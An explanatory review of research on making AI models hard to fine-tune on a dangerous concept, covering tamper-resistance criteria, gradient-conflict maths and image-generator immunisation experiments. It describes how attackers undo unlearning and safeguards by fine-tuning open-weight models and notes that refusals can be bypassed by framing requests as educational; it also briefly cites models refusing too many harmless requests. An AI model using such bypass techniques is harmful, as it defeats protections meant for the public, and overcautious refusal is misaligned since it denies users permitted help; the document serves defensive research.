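# Collateral damage when making a model selectively unable to learn a concept

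## What it means to make one concept hard to learn

Some AI developers and researchers try to build models that cannot easily learn one chosen subject, usually one they consider dangerous, such as the biology of pathogens. They want the model to stay poor at that subject even if somebody later trains it on papers and textbooks about it, and they want its other abilities to stay as they were. This is difficult because a neural network stores related subjects in overlapping parts of itself, so making pathogen biology hard to learn tends to make the model worse at ordinary biology too. Collateral damage means this loss, whether of abilities the model had or of its capacity to learn new ones.

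The target concept is the subject a developer wants to block, or the target domain if it is a whole field. The retained abilities are those the model should keep. Researchers often use a collection of text to represent each, called the forget set and the retain set respectively.

### Training, and training again

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and calculates an error. The loss is the average error over a body of text. A model with a low loss on medical articles predicts medical text well, and researchers often use this loss as a stand-in for medical ability.

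The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each step. The program repeats this process on one batch of text after another. The procedure has no mechanism for storing each fact separately, and each step adjusts all the weights that contributed to the error, including weights that other subjects depend on.

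Pretraining is the first and longest run of this procedure, over a broad collection of text that can reach trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen dataset. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. This is part of why fine-tuning is so much cheaper. They note that even an attack that needs thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

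A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can monitor how customers use the model and withdraw it if it turns out badly, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the weights for anyone to download. Users of an open-weight model can delete any filter that came with it and, with some data and a computer, fine-tune it on whatever they like. Casper and colleagues conclude that users can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can at most hope to make this laborious.

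According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released recent models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year. Abilities that called for safeguards in a closed model should therefore soon appear in a model that anyone can retrain.

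### Refusing, not knowing, having forgotten, being slow to learn

A developer who wants to keep a model away from pathogen biology may be after any of four results, and people often confuse them.

A developer can train the model to refuse questions about the concept while the knowledge stays in the weights. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, call this suppression. A user can often get around it by presenting a harmful request as an educational one, and fine-tuning can remove it.

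A model may not know a concept because the developer left the relevant text out of pretraining, but it can still use material about the concept that someone gives it, and someone can also teach it the concept later. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them once researchers gave it the source material.

A model may also lack a piece of knowledge because of unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove something it had learned. It is hard to establish that the knowledge is gone, and Siddiqui and colleagues review evidence that unlearning often leaves traces from which it can re-emerge. Casper and colleagues found that attackers had consistently undone the leading unlearning methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps. The best defences designed to withstand tampering had lasted several hundred steps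 in tests by independent teams.

Non-learnability differs from the other three properties because it concerns how the model responds to future training. Here it means that further training on the target raises ability only slowly. For example, two models may fail the same virology exam today, but one may need twenty times as much training text as the other to pass. Resistance is the amount of training needed to bring that ability to a stated level. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) say that learning the target remains possible, and that the developer's aim is to make it require more training while preserving useful abilities. They measure this training in tokens, counting how much medical text an attacker must use before a protected model predicts such text as well as an ordinary one. Other researchers count training steps or computing time.

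Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing knowledge from a model does not guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it. The speed of relearning depends on how the weights respond to gradient descent, so a model can hold no information about a subject and still learn it quickly.

The update rule suggests two ways to slow learning down. The gradient on the target text can be tiny, so that each step makes little progress. Or the loss can curve so sharply in some directions that only very short steps are safe, which makes progress in the other directions very slow. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that uses both. However, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026)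 proves that, against a broad class of such methods, an attacker who knows enough can restore fast learning by making the model somewhat larger. Any figure for resistance therefore applies only to an attacker with a particular budget and level of skill.

### Four conditions for an immunised model

Researchers call defences of this sort "immunisation". *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) sets out what a successful defence must achieve. It assumes an attacker who has enough data to train a harmful model but cannot afford to build a language model from scratch, since anyone who could would not need the protected model.

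The first requirement is resistance to harmful training. Let f(t) be a score for how harmful the model is after t steps of that training, and let φ be the highest score the defender will accept. A model has strong resistance if f(t) stays at or below φ for every t, and weak resistance if f(t) stays below φ for more steps than the attacker's budget allows. Given what Casper and colleagues say about enough fine-tuning on enough data, weak resistance is the realistic target, and non-learnability is weak resistance in this sense. To test it, the 2024 paper recommends attacking the model with as much data as possible and across a wide range of learning rates, from one too low to teach anything to one so high that it wrecks the model.

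Stability means that the immunised model performs about as well on harmless tasks as the original model, before any further training of either. Researchers can check this with standard language-model tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions across dozens of school and professional subjects.

A defence has to generalise because the defender will not have the attacker's data. If it is built on one set of harmful examples, it has to hold against others, which may come from the same domain or a different one. Holding against examples from a different domain is much harder. To test this, a tester can build the defence on all but one category, such as questions about animal abuse, and then attack with the category left out.

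Trainability means the immunised model can still learn harmless things at a normal pace. If the original model reaches a certain score on a new harmless task after t₁ steps, the immunised model should reach about the same score after t₂ steps, with t₂ close to t₁. The test has to use tasks the model is bad at to begin with, since otherwise there is nothing to learn. Rosati and colleagues suggest tasks such as turning text into structured data.

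An immunised model can be stable, meaning that it performs as well as before on harmless tasks, and still lose trainability, the ability to learn new harmless material at a normal speed. Suppose a laboratory downloads an immunised model that passes every biology exam as before. When the laboratory fine-tunes the model on its own harmless reports, training takes ten times as long as it should. Exams given on the day of release would not have revealed this problem. The method that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2026 is close to a pure example, because it leaves the model's outputs essentially unchanged but slows learning on all data, including harmless data.

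The 2024 paper lists trainability as optional because a model without it would still be protected against attack. But a model that cannot learn at all would easily meet the other conditions, and it is no longer selective in any useful sense. Rosati and colleagues expected that people with innocent purposes would press to undo a defence that got in their way. By 2026, Nguyen and colleagues' definition required an immunised model both to keep its general abilities and to adapt to benign tasks.

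### Why the damage spreads

In the standard example, from Siddiqui and colleagues, vaccine developers and people who want to synthesise a pathogen both need virology. Much of what they must know is the same, such as how a virus enters a cell or which changes make it spread more easily. A network that learned both kinds of knowledge from the same body of text need not store the shared part twice.

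*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) defines entanglement as the degree to which two domains share structure in a network. They may share representations (the internal patterns of activity that stand for things), the pathways that process them, or weights. When a developer changes shared weights to impair the model on the target, the model also gets worse at the retained subject that relies on them, an instance of what researchers call gradient conflict. The adjacent domain, which is the retained subject closest to the target, is the most exposed. If the target is medicine, for example, the adjacent domain is biology. Specificity is the degree to which the damage stays within the target.

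For years this account was mostly an intuition. Wybitul and colleagues ran the first controlled test of it. They trained otherwise similar models with different degrees of entanglement and found that forgetting caused more collateral damage in the more entangled ones.

Entanglement also helps the attacker. If a model keeps its general knowledge of virology, the dangerous part is easier to teach it, and Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a large model may be able to piece together a hazardous ability from harmless facts left intact. A developer who spares the adjacent domain may therefore leave the model a way to acquire the target concept, but blocking it would damage the adjacent domain. How serious this dilemma is in practice has to be tested empirically, and may differ from one pair of subjects to another.

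### Where the idea came from

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed what they called task blocking: training a model so that adapting it to a harmful task costs more, while it stays useful for desired ones. Their standard was a demanding one. An attacker should do no better with the released model than with a network whose weights are random. For a fixed number n of training examples, they defined the attacker's benefit as

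best score from the released model − best score from a random network

with the same n examples and the same effort for both. If the benefit is zero or less, pretraining has given the attacker no head start. They also described a version for attackers with plentiful data, which counts the computing time saved, but did not test it.

The method uses a simulated attacker, which fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for several steps in an inner loop. An outer loop adjusts the original weights so that this fine-tuning leaves the model performing poorly on the harmful task. It also trains the model on the desired task so that the network as a whole keeps working.

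The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The desired task was to identify a person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. Pronouns in the biographies were replaced with "they", because otherwise even a random network learned to identify gender with over 90 per cent accuracy from ten examples. The attacker then had 50 attempts to find good fine-tuning settings. At every amount of data tested, the blocked model identified gender about as well as a random network. An older technique, which strips gender information from the model without simulating the attacker's fine-tuning, made no visible difference once the attacker had fine-tuned, so the simulation seems to have been what made the blocking work.

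The experiment is much less informative about collateral damage. This first demonstration of selective non-learnability measured only one retained ability, identifying professions, and the method had trained the model on that task throughout. The model kept the ability and even learned the task from few examples better than the ordinary BERT-tiny, but Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison favoured their model. They left to future work whether such a model could still learn desired tasks outside its training.

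Four years later, Siddiqui and colleagues argued more broadly that controlling what a model is capable of should be a goal in its own right, with limits that hold in every context. Alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values, depends on context, since a request that is fine in a classroom may be unacceptable elsewhere. Developers could impose capability limits through the training data, the weights, or filters around the finished system. Users can remove the filters from open-weight models, and Siddiqui and colleagues judged control of the training data to be the strongest remaining defence for those models.

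They also took up the objection that removing hazardous knowledge is futile because knowledge in a large model is too diffuse and interconnected to remove any of it without degrading general reasoning. They replied that making attacks harder is useful in itself, because most realistic attackers have limited resources. This answers the concern that removal will be imperfect, but not really the concern about degraded reasoning, which is a claim about collateral damage and needs measurements. Siddiqui and colleagues did conjecture that capability control, more than alignment proper, causes most of the performance loss from safety training, but they supported this by pointing out that models refuse too many harmless requests, which is little evidence of lost knowledge.

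### What to ask of each attempt

Measurements of collateral damage have to come from particular attempts to make a concept hard to learn. One question for comparing those attempts is what the model lost. It may have lost knowledge or the capacity to learn, and the loss may affect subjects closely related to the target concept or far from it.

An average over general text can hide collateral damage. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medicine, biology suffered less than medicine but far more than general subjects, so testing only on general text would have missed most of the damage.

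Glarou and Jaggi's largest model has about a billion parameters, and Henderson and colleagues' model was far smaller. The models that developers worry about are much bigger. A larger model might have more room to keep neighbouring subjects apart, which would reduce the collateral damage, or it might form more connections between them, which would increase it.

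## How tasks that share a network help and harm each other

Long before anyone tried to make a concept hard to learn, researchers in multitask learning studied when a network should learn several tasks at once and when the tasks interfere with each other. A task here is one job with its own loss, such as predicting how far to turn a steering wheel. Their results explain much of the collateral damage from removing a concept. If a change to the weights lowers the loss on two tasks, reversing it raises the loss on both.

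### The case for learning tasks together

In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) argued for joint training using small networks with one hidden layer, a row of units between the input and the output. This layer fed several outputs, one per task, so the gradients from all the tasks added up in the weights below it. One network learned to steer a simulated car from images of the road and to report eight other things, such as the number of lanes and the position of the road's edges. Its steering error was 16 per cent lower than that of the best network trained on the same images for steering alone.

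A harder test used the records of 14,199 hospital patients with pneumonia. The main task was to identify those at low risk of death before any laboratory results came in, so the network could not use those results as inputs. Caruana instead trained it to predict them as extra outputs. This reduced errors by 6 to 12 per cent, depending on how many patients the network had to select, though only the three smaller improvements were statistically significant.

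The extra tasks helped because the tasks were related, not because of some side effect such as added noise, which sometimes improves training. When Caruana shuffled the extra answers among the training examples, so that each patient had somebody else's laboratory results, the benefit disappeared. When two tasks need the same feature, the network gets two training signals for it. Training on an easy task can also produce a feature that a hard task needs but would not have produced alone.

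Caruana also trained a network on 120 simple functions of six variables and measured how strongly each output depended on each hidden unit. Functions with more variables in common shared more units, and functions with none in common tended to use different ones, although the training data didn't indicate which functions were related. This was an early measurement of what Wybitul and colleagues call entanglement, which in this case arose from ordinary training.

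### Negative transfer

Joint training did not always help. When Caruana added a second way of scoring risk to the pneumonia network, errors fell by 11 per cent for the tenth of patients at lowest risk, but rose by 2 per cent when the network had to select half of the patients. The 2 per cent rise was too small to be sure it was real.

Negative transfer is worse performance on one task because the model also trained on another. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave it a formal definition. Let A be a training method, M the data for the main task, and S extra data from some other source. The negative transfer gap is

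error of A(S, M) − error of A(∅, M)

where ∅ means no extra data and both terms are errors on the main task. Negative transfer occurs if the gap is positive. The definition compares a method with itself, because a comparison with the best possible method would blame the extra data for faults in the method.

Wang and colleagues measured this gap for a network that sorted photographs of office objects, with product pictures from Amazon as the extra data. The Amazon pictures raised accuracy by 74 percentage points when the main task had no labelled photographs and by 28 points when a tenth of its training photographs had labels, but lowered it by 5 points when half had labels. The extra data stopped helping once the main task had enough labelled data of its own. By the same reasoning, a retained subject with plenty of its own training text probably loses less when a developer removes a neighbouring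 subject.

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, studied capacity, meaning how much the shared part of a network can represent. In their simplest model, a shared module reduces each input to r numbers, and each of k tasks has its own small module. If r is at least k, the shared module can hold a separate solution for each task, so the tasks need not affect each other. If r is smaller, the tasks have to share those numbers, which can help or harm them.

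In an experiment on six text-classification tasks, the best shared network had a capacity of 100, compared with 1,205 for six separate networks combined. Its average accuracy was also higher, at 85.1 per cent compared with 82.6. But accuracy fell on two of the six tasks, including sorting questions by type, where it dropped from 85.7 to 78.7 per cent.

Even closely related tasks can interfere with each other. Wu and colleagues built pairs of artificial tasks with nearly the same correct rule and varied only the directions in which the inputs spread. Joint training helped when both tasks' inputs spread in the same directions, but when the directions differed, it hurt until the extra task had many examples.

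### Conflicting gradients and gradient surgery

A gradient has one number for every weight, so it has a length and a direction. The dot product of two gradients, written g₁·g₂, multiplies them weight by weight and adds the results. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, called two task gradients conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is negative. A small step down one task's gradient then raises the other task's loss. They argued that conflict alone does no harm, since a small step down the average of the two gradients still lowers the total loss. Conflict becomes harmful when the loss is sharply curved and one gradient is so much larger than the other that it dominates the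 average. Each step then improves the dominant task less, and harms the other task more, than the gradients predict.

Their remedy, gradient surgery, cuts out the part of each gradient that opposes the other. If g₁ and g₂ conflict, it replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

where ‖g₂‖ is the length of g₂. The result is at right angles to g₂. The method treats g₂ in the same way and leaves gradients alone if they do not conflict.

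Yu and colleagues split a collection of small photographs into 20 tasks. Separate networks reached 67.7 per cent accuracy, and one shared network trained with gradient surgery reached 71 per cent. On 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, ordinary joint training succeeded on fewer than half, and gradient surgery succeeded on about 70 per cent. Separate controllers eventually matched gradient surgery but needed about 15 million more samples.

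*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticised gradient surgery for having no clear objective and for a convergence proof that covers only two tasks. The method also depends on handling the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

### Which tasks make good partners

Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, trained a network on every combination of five vision tasks, 31 in all, using about four million indoor images. They compared the network trained on each pair of tasks with two separate networks, each with half the computing budget.

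In the smaller network, learning to predict which way surfaces face improved performance on every task it was paired with, by 1 to 12 per cent. Performance on surface direction itself was 5 per cent worse on average, so a task can help others without benefiting in return.

The similarity between two tasks was a poor predictor of whether training them together would help. Depth and surface direction both describe three-dimensional shape, yet the two tasks did slightly worse when trained together than when trained separately. Training alongside object labelling made edge detection 35 per cent worse in the smaller network and 28 per cent better in one with about four times as many parameters. Across all pairs of tasks, the effects of joint training in the two networks were uncorrelated.

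Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, found a cheaper way to measure these relationships. During a single joint training run, they took a trial step on task i alone, checked the loss on task j, and recorded the affinity of i for j:

1 − (loss on j after the step / loss on j before it)

A positive affinity means that the training step on task i helped task j. Each group of compatible tasks then had its own network. On five vision tasks, this lowered the total loss by 10 per cent compared with training all five together. On nine facial-attribute tasks, it beat gradient surgery, although the groups used several networks and gradient surgery used only one.

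Early in training, the facial-attribute tasks all helped one another about equally, perhaps because the network was still learning general features of faces. Their affinities diverged later. The training settings also mattered. Groups that were best at double the learning rate were 1 to 3 per cent less accurate than the best groups at the normal rate. Affinity therefore depends on the network and the stage of training as well as on the two tasks, so medicine and biology may be more closely entangled in one model than in another.

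### Revisions since 2025

All of these experiments date from 2021 or earlier, and they used small networks and mostly images. Gradient conflict is still a standard explanation for negative transfer. *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* (2025) treats it as a main cause, and *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) uses it to explain why language models get worse at some languages while training on others. The 2026 paper adds that the conflict varies from one part of the model to another.

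Conflict between tasks can be temporary, however. In *TRINITY* (2026), a paper on detecting video highlights, the gradients of three tasks conflicted only early in training. The cosines between the gradients then settled near zero, with or without a method for reducing conflict.

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, made a larger revision. Gradient surgery treats negative transfer as a fault in the training procedure, which a better procedure might correct. Khan proved that some of it is unavoidable. Suppose that several tasks rely on one shared representation, which can carry at most C bits of information about the input. Then

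total of the information it carries about each task ≤ C + redundancy

where redundancy measures how much the tasks' correct answers overlap. Related tasks can use the same bits, but unrelated tasks compete for them. With 12 bits and no redundancy, three tasks can have 4 bits each on average, and six tasks only 2.

Khan also examined whether the gradient cosine is a fair measure of how related two tasks are. In a simplified linear model, the cosine has the same sign as the correlation between the tasks' answers if the gradients are first adjusted for how the inputs vary. Without that adjustment, the signs can differ.

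### What happens when a developer removes one of the tasks

Let g_T be the gradient of the loss on the target concept and g_R the gradient of the loss on the retained abilities. An ordinary training step on the target moves the weights by −ηg_T, where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on the retained abilities changes by about −η g_R·g_T. When the dot product is positive, learning the target also improves the retained abilities.

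To make the model worse at the target, a developer can step the other way, by +ηg_T. Then

change in target loss ≈ η‖g_T‖²

change in retained loss ≈ η g_R·g_T

The second line is the benefit from joint training with its sign reversed, so if two tasks help each other in training, removing one harms the other. Removal is easy when the tasks' gradients conflict, because a small step that weakens the target also improves the retained abilities.

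Suppose both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is 0.5. A step with η = 0.10 then raises the target loss by 0.10 and the retained loss by 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05.

The developer can avoid this damage with the same projection that gradient surgery uses. Removing the part of g_T that lies along g_R leaves g_T − 0.5g_R. The dot product of this new direction with g_R is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the retained loss does not change. Its dot product with g_T is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so the target loss rises by 0.075 instead of 0.10. The projected step keeps 75 per cent of the effect on the target loss. In general, it keeps a fraction 1 − c², where c is the cosine between the two gradients.

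| Cosine between the gradients | Rise in retained loss when an unprojected step raises target loss by 0.10 | Share of the effect on the target left after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.099 | 2% |

At a cosine of 1, nothing is left. At lower cosines, the developer can compensate with a higher learning rate. The rate has to be a third higher at a cosine of 0.5, which is manageable, but about 50 times higher at 0.99, where an approximation for small steps is unlikely to hold.

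Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, worked out the best that any small step can achieve. They required the step to be no longer than R and to raise the target loss by at least Q, and looked for the step that costs the retained abilities least. If both gradients have length 1, their result means that some retained loss is unavoidable whenever

cosine > √(1 − Q²/R²)

With R = 0.10 and Q = 0.08, the threshold is 0.6, so a developer could avoid damage at a cosine of 0.5 but not at 0.8. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves a related result for single directions in weight space. If the gradients for forgetting and retaining conflict strongly along a direction, a step along it that improves one objective must worsen the other.

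Measurements suggest that the overlap can be large. *UNO* (2025) reports a cosine of about 0.8 between target and retained gradients in generative models before unlearning, a level at which projection would keep about a third of the effect. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) compared several unlearning methods for language models and found that, in all of them, the gradient for forgetting the target pointed against the gradient for retaining the rest, as expected if the two subjects had helped each other in training.

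*Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) considered whether projection might leave too little of the gradient when the gradients are closely aligned. It reports non-zero cosines for most of the unlearning process in an image classifier and concludes that the gradients were not highly aligned. Non-zero cosines don't support that conclusion, because a cosine of 0.95 is also non-zero and would mean the gradients were closely aligned. The conclusion requires cosines well below 1.

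Developers can also try to change the cosine between the target and retained gradients. *UNO* adds a loss term that pushes the two gradients towards a right angle. *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025) uses an objective that favours weights at which forgetting and retaining require similar updates. In the *UNO* experiments, the cosine fell as unlearning went on, even under plain gradient surgery. Chen and colleagues warn that forgetting and retaining can become harder to reconcile after several rounds of unlearning the same data.

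### Limits of the calculation

The calculation is a first-order approximation, meaning that it treats the loss as a straight slope around the current weights. A model that has trained for a long time on its retained data is near the bottom of a valley in the retained loss, where the average retained gradient is close to zero. The dot product is then close to zero as well, however much the two subjects share, and the formula predicts almost no damage. But a step away from the bottom of a valley still goes uphill. If g_T has length 1, a better approximation is

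change in retained loss ≈ η g_R·g_T + ½η²h

where h is the curvature of the retained loss along g_T, or how quickly the slope steepens in that direction. With g_R at zero, h at 10 and η at 0.10, the retained loss rises by ½ × 0.01 × 10 = 0.05, as much as in the earlier example. Doubling the step makes the rise four times as large. Damage of this kind can look negligible at first and then grow quickly.

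*Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) uses a retained loss that measures how far the altered model's outputs have moved from the original's. This loss has no gradient at the start, when the two models are the same. The method's projection removes the overlap between target and retained gradients only to first order.

The average gradient can also be zero when individual texts have large gradients that cancel out. Some retained texts may then get much worse while others improve. It is safer to take the step and measure the losses afterwards, as Fifty and colleagues did. The affinities they computed from these trial steps grouped facial-attribute tasks better than gradient cosines did, though the two did equally well on the five vision tasks.

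The formula also describes only the immediate change in loss, whereas non-learnability concerns later training. An attacker's first fine-tuning step lowers the target loss by about η‖g_T‖², so a larger target gradient g_T helps the attacker. Raising the target loss may enlarge g_T, and the model would then start out worse at the target but learn it faster. To slow the attacker, a developer has to keep the gradient small or the curvature high throughout the attacker's fine-tuning.

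Changing weights to stop a model learning a concept may well also slow its learning of retained abilities that use those weights, but joint-training experiments do not measure this. The nearest evidence comes from Standley and colleagues, who compared their results with an earlier transfer-learning study that tested how well a network trained on one vision task could then learn another. They found no correlation between how well pairs of tasks did in sequence and how well they did when trained together. A gradient cosine measured in the finished model may therefore be a poor predictor of how easily that model will later learn a retained subject.

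## Image generators made resistant to learning a style or object

The direct way to test whether a defence has harmed later learning is to fine-tune the altered model on something harmless. Zheng and Yeh (2023) did this in *IMMA* with Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. They wanted fine-tuning to work badly for a chosen object, person or painter's style, but still work for other things.

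Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and a caption. The loss is the squared error of the prediction. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time. The network uses the caption through its cross-attention layers.

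People can teach an image generator something new from a handful of images. DreamBooth adjusts the model's weights until a made-up word stands for, say, a particular dog. Textual Inversion leaves the weights alone and learns only the numbers that represent the new word. LoRA adds small matrices to the existing weights and trains only those. Earlier defences altered the images instead of the model, adding changes too faint to see that disrupt fine-tuning, but every artist had to do this before publishing. IMMA makes the developer who releases the model responsible for protection instead.

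### The inner and outer loops

Let θ be the weights the developer will release, φ the weights that the attacker's fine-tuning changes, and L the fine-tuning loss on the target concept. IMMA looks for the θ that gives the

maximum of L(θ, φ*), where φ* is the φ that minimises L(θ, φ)

The attacker picks the best φ for a given θ, and the developer picks the θ for which even that best φ is bad. Each round of the procedure has four steps:

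1. The program draws two separate batches of pictures of the target, such as paintings in the style of Van Gogh.
2. The inner loop takes one fine-tuning step on the first batch, as an attacker would. It carries on from where the previous round's attacker stopped, because a complete fine-tuning run in every round would cost too much.
3. If the attacker's weights include some of the model's own, the program copies their new values into the model.
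4. The outer loop measures the loss on the second batch and moves the cross-attention weights uphill, so that the loss after fine-tuning rises.

A thousand rounds took six minutes on one graphics processor. Zheng and Yeh tried leaving out the inner loop and only raising the loss on a wooden pot. This ruined the model, which then produced poor images when they fine-tuned it on a purse. When they left out the carrying over in step 2 or the copying in step 3, the model still learned the target during fine-tuning.

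IMMA's objective only raises the loss on the target concept and has no term for other concepts, whereas Henderson and colleagues trained their model on the desired task throughout. Collateral damage can therefore be expected for any concept that relies on the same cross-attention weights.

### What IMMA cost other concepts

Zheng and Yeh first tested whether IMMA could stop a model from relearning an erased concept. They started with versions of Stable Diffusion that ​each had one of ten kinds of object erased by an earlier method, ESD. They then used LoRA to fine-tune each version on 20 images of the missing object, and used an image classifier to measure how often the model drew it correctly. They also measured accuracy on the other nine kinds of object before and after IMMA.

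| Blocked object | Target after fine-tuning, without IMMA | Target after fine-tuning, with IMMA | Other objects before IMMA | Other objects after IMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 80.2% | 0.4% | 64.9% | 57.6% |
| Garbage truck | 40.8% | 7.6% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| Cassette player | 2.0% | 0.2% | 72.0% | 46.4% |
| Average of all ten | 45.5% | 2.2% | 70.6% | 49.3% |

On average, IMMA almost entirely prevented relearning, but performance on the other objects fell by 21 percentage points. Zheng and Yeh acknowledged this as a limitation. The loss varied widely and did not correspond to the size of the benefit. Blocking the French horn gave the second-largest benefit of the ten and lowered performance on the other objects by 7 points. Blocking the cassette player lowered it by 26 points, although fine-tuning had barely taught the model to draw one even without IMMA.

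For painters' styles, IMMA made the fine-tuned model's images 15 to 40 per cent less similar to reference images in the target style, depending on the artist. Similarity was measured with DINO, a network that compares images by their visual features.

The 21-point loss is a loss of present ability. To test the capacity to learn, Zheng and Yeh used ten particular things, such as one motorbike and one house plant, with four to six photographs of each. They blocked one, then fine-tuned both the immunised model and the ordinary model on it and on the others. Let S_target be the similarity between the two models' images of the blocked thing, and S_other the same for the other things. Their score was

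(S_other − S_target) / S_other

The score was positive for every object and fine-tuning method. Measured with DINO, it averaged 28 per cent for DreamBooth and 47 per cent for Textual Inversion. IMMA therefore changed how the model learned the target more than how it learned other things, which is evidence of some specificity.

Zheng and Yeh also concluded that IMMA did not hurt the model's ability to learn the other concepts, but the score cannot show this. It is 33 per cent when S_other is 0.9 and S_target is 0.6, and also when they are 0.6 and 0.4, although the model's learning of other concepts has changed far more in the second case.

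A second team found that the damage was considerable. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, repeated the experiment with 26 objects. In one case they blocked a toy tortoise and then fine-tuned the model on a bass guitar. Across the 26 models, images of the harmless object matched their captions and reference photographs much less well after IMMA than after ordinary fine-tuning. (IMMA has also given weak results as a baseline on simple linear models.)

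Abdalla and colleagues were promoting a rival method, GIFT, which alternates between training on harmless images and damaging the model on the target. Models treated with GIFT learned harmless objects about as well as the untreated model did, but they resisted learning the target less than models treated with IMMA. When fine-tuned on Van Gogh's style, the GIFT model resisted for about 600 steps, then began to reproduce the attacker's training images, though it still could not apply the style to a new subject such as a cat. The IMMA model produced noise throughout. Abdalla and colleagues added that GIFT may still damage harmless concepts that look like the blocked one.

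### Blocking several concepts

Developers will usually want to block more than one concept, and the simplest way is to run IMMA once for each. Zheng and Yeh tried this with a car, a castle and a guitar, and found that repeated runs degraded the model on other concepts as well as the three targets.

Zheng and Yeh (2024), in *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging*, proposed blocking several concepts together. In each round, their method, MIMA, makes one copy of the model for each concept and fine-tunes each copy for one step. It then merges the copies, and the outer loop raises the merged model's loss on all the concepts.

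For most weights, merging means taking the average. For the cross-attention matrices that process the caption, MIMA finds the matrix W that

minimises ‖C_r W − C_r W₀‖², subject to C W = O

Here W₀ is the original matrix, C represents the target captions, O holds the outputs that the separate copies give for them, and C_r represents ordinary captions such as "artwork". For each target caption, the merged matrix must give the same output as the copy made for that target. Within that constraint, it stays as close as possible to the original matrix on ordinary captions. Zheng and Yeh included the ordinary captions to help preserve the model's ability to learn other things.

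The MIMA experiment tested three sets of three objects, again starting from models from which the objects had been erased. After fine-tuning, average accuracy on the targets was 39.0 per cent without MIMA and 1.4 per cent with it. Accuracy on the other objects fell from 81.7 to 77.1 per cent, a drop of about 5 points, compared with 21 points when IMMA blocked a single object. However, the two experiments started from models with different erasure methods, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from MIMA.

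It is harder to judge whether collateral damage increases with the number of concepts blocked. Zheng and Yeh ran five sets of two concepts and five sets of three, and computed a score much like the earlier one for learning other things, where a lower score means a smaller gap between targets and other concepts. Averaging their results for MIMA gives 4.7 per cent for two concepts and 4.6 for three when CLIP, another image-comparison network, measures similarity. With DINO the averages are 17.1 and 14.9 per cent. The DINO averages are weak evidence of slightly worse specificity with three concepts, because individual sets ranged from 7 to 23 per cent, the sets contained different objects, and Zheng and Yeh ran each experiment only once. Results for two and three concepts are also little guide to what would happen if a developer blocked fifty jointly. The damage does seem to increase when a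 developer blocks concepts one after another.

### Keeping out a person's likeness

Zheng and Yeh also tried IMMA on faces. Fine-tuning the protected model on photographs of a particular person no longer made it produce that person, though their only evidence was example pictures. In *Beyond Memorization*, Kothandaraman and Pytlarz (2025) asked whether a model can learn from pictures of a person during the developer's own training without learning to reproduce that person.

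They first argued that preventing a model from copying individual photographs is not enough. Suppose that a share α of the training images show a recognisable Tom Cruise. Let δ be the largest difference, over all possible sets of images, between the probability the model gives to a set and the share of training images in it. The images that show Tom Cruise are one such set, so

chance that a generated image shows him ≥ α − δ

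and, if α is larger than δ, over N independent images

chance that at least one shows him ≥ 1 − (1 − α + δ)^N

A model that closely matches its training data must sometimes produce the people in it. If α is 0.001 and δ is 0.0005, the chance of this happening at least once in 10,000 images is more than 99 per cent.

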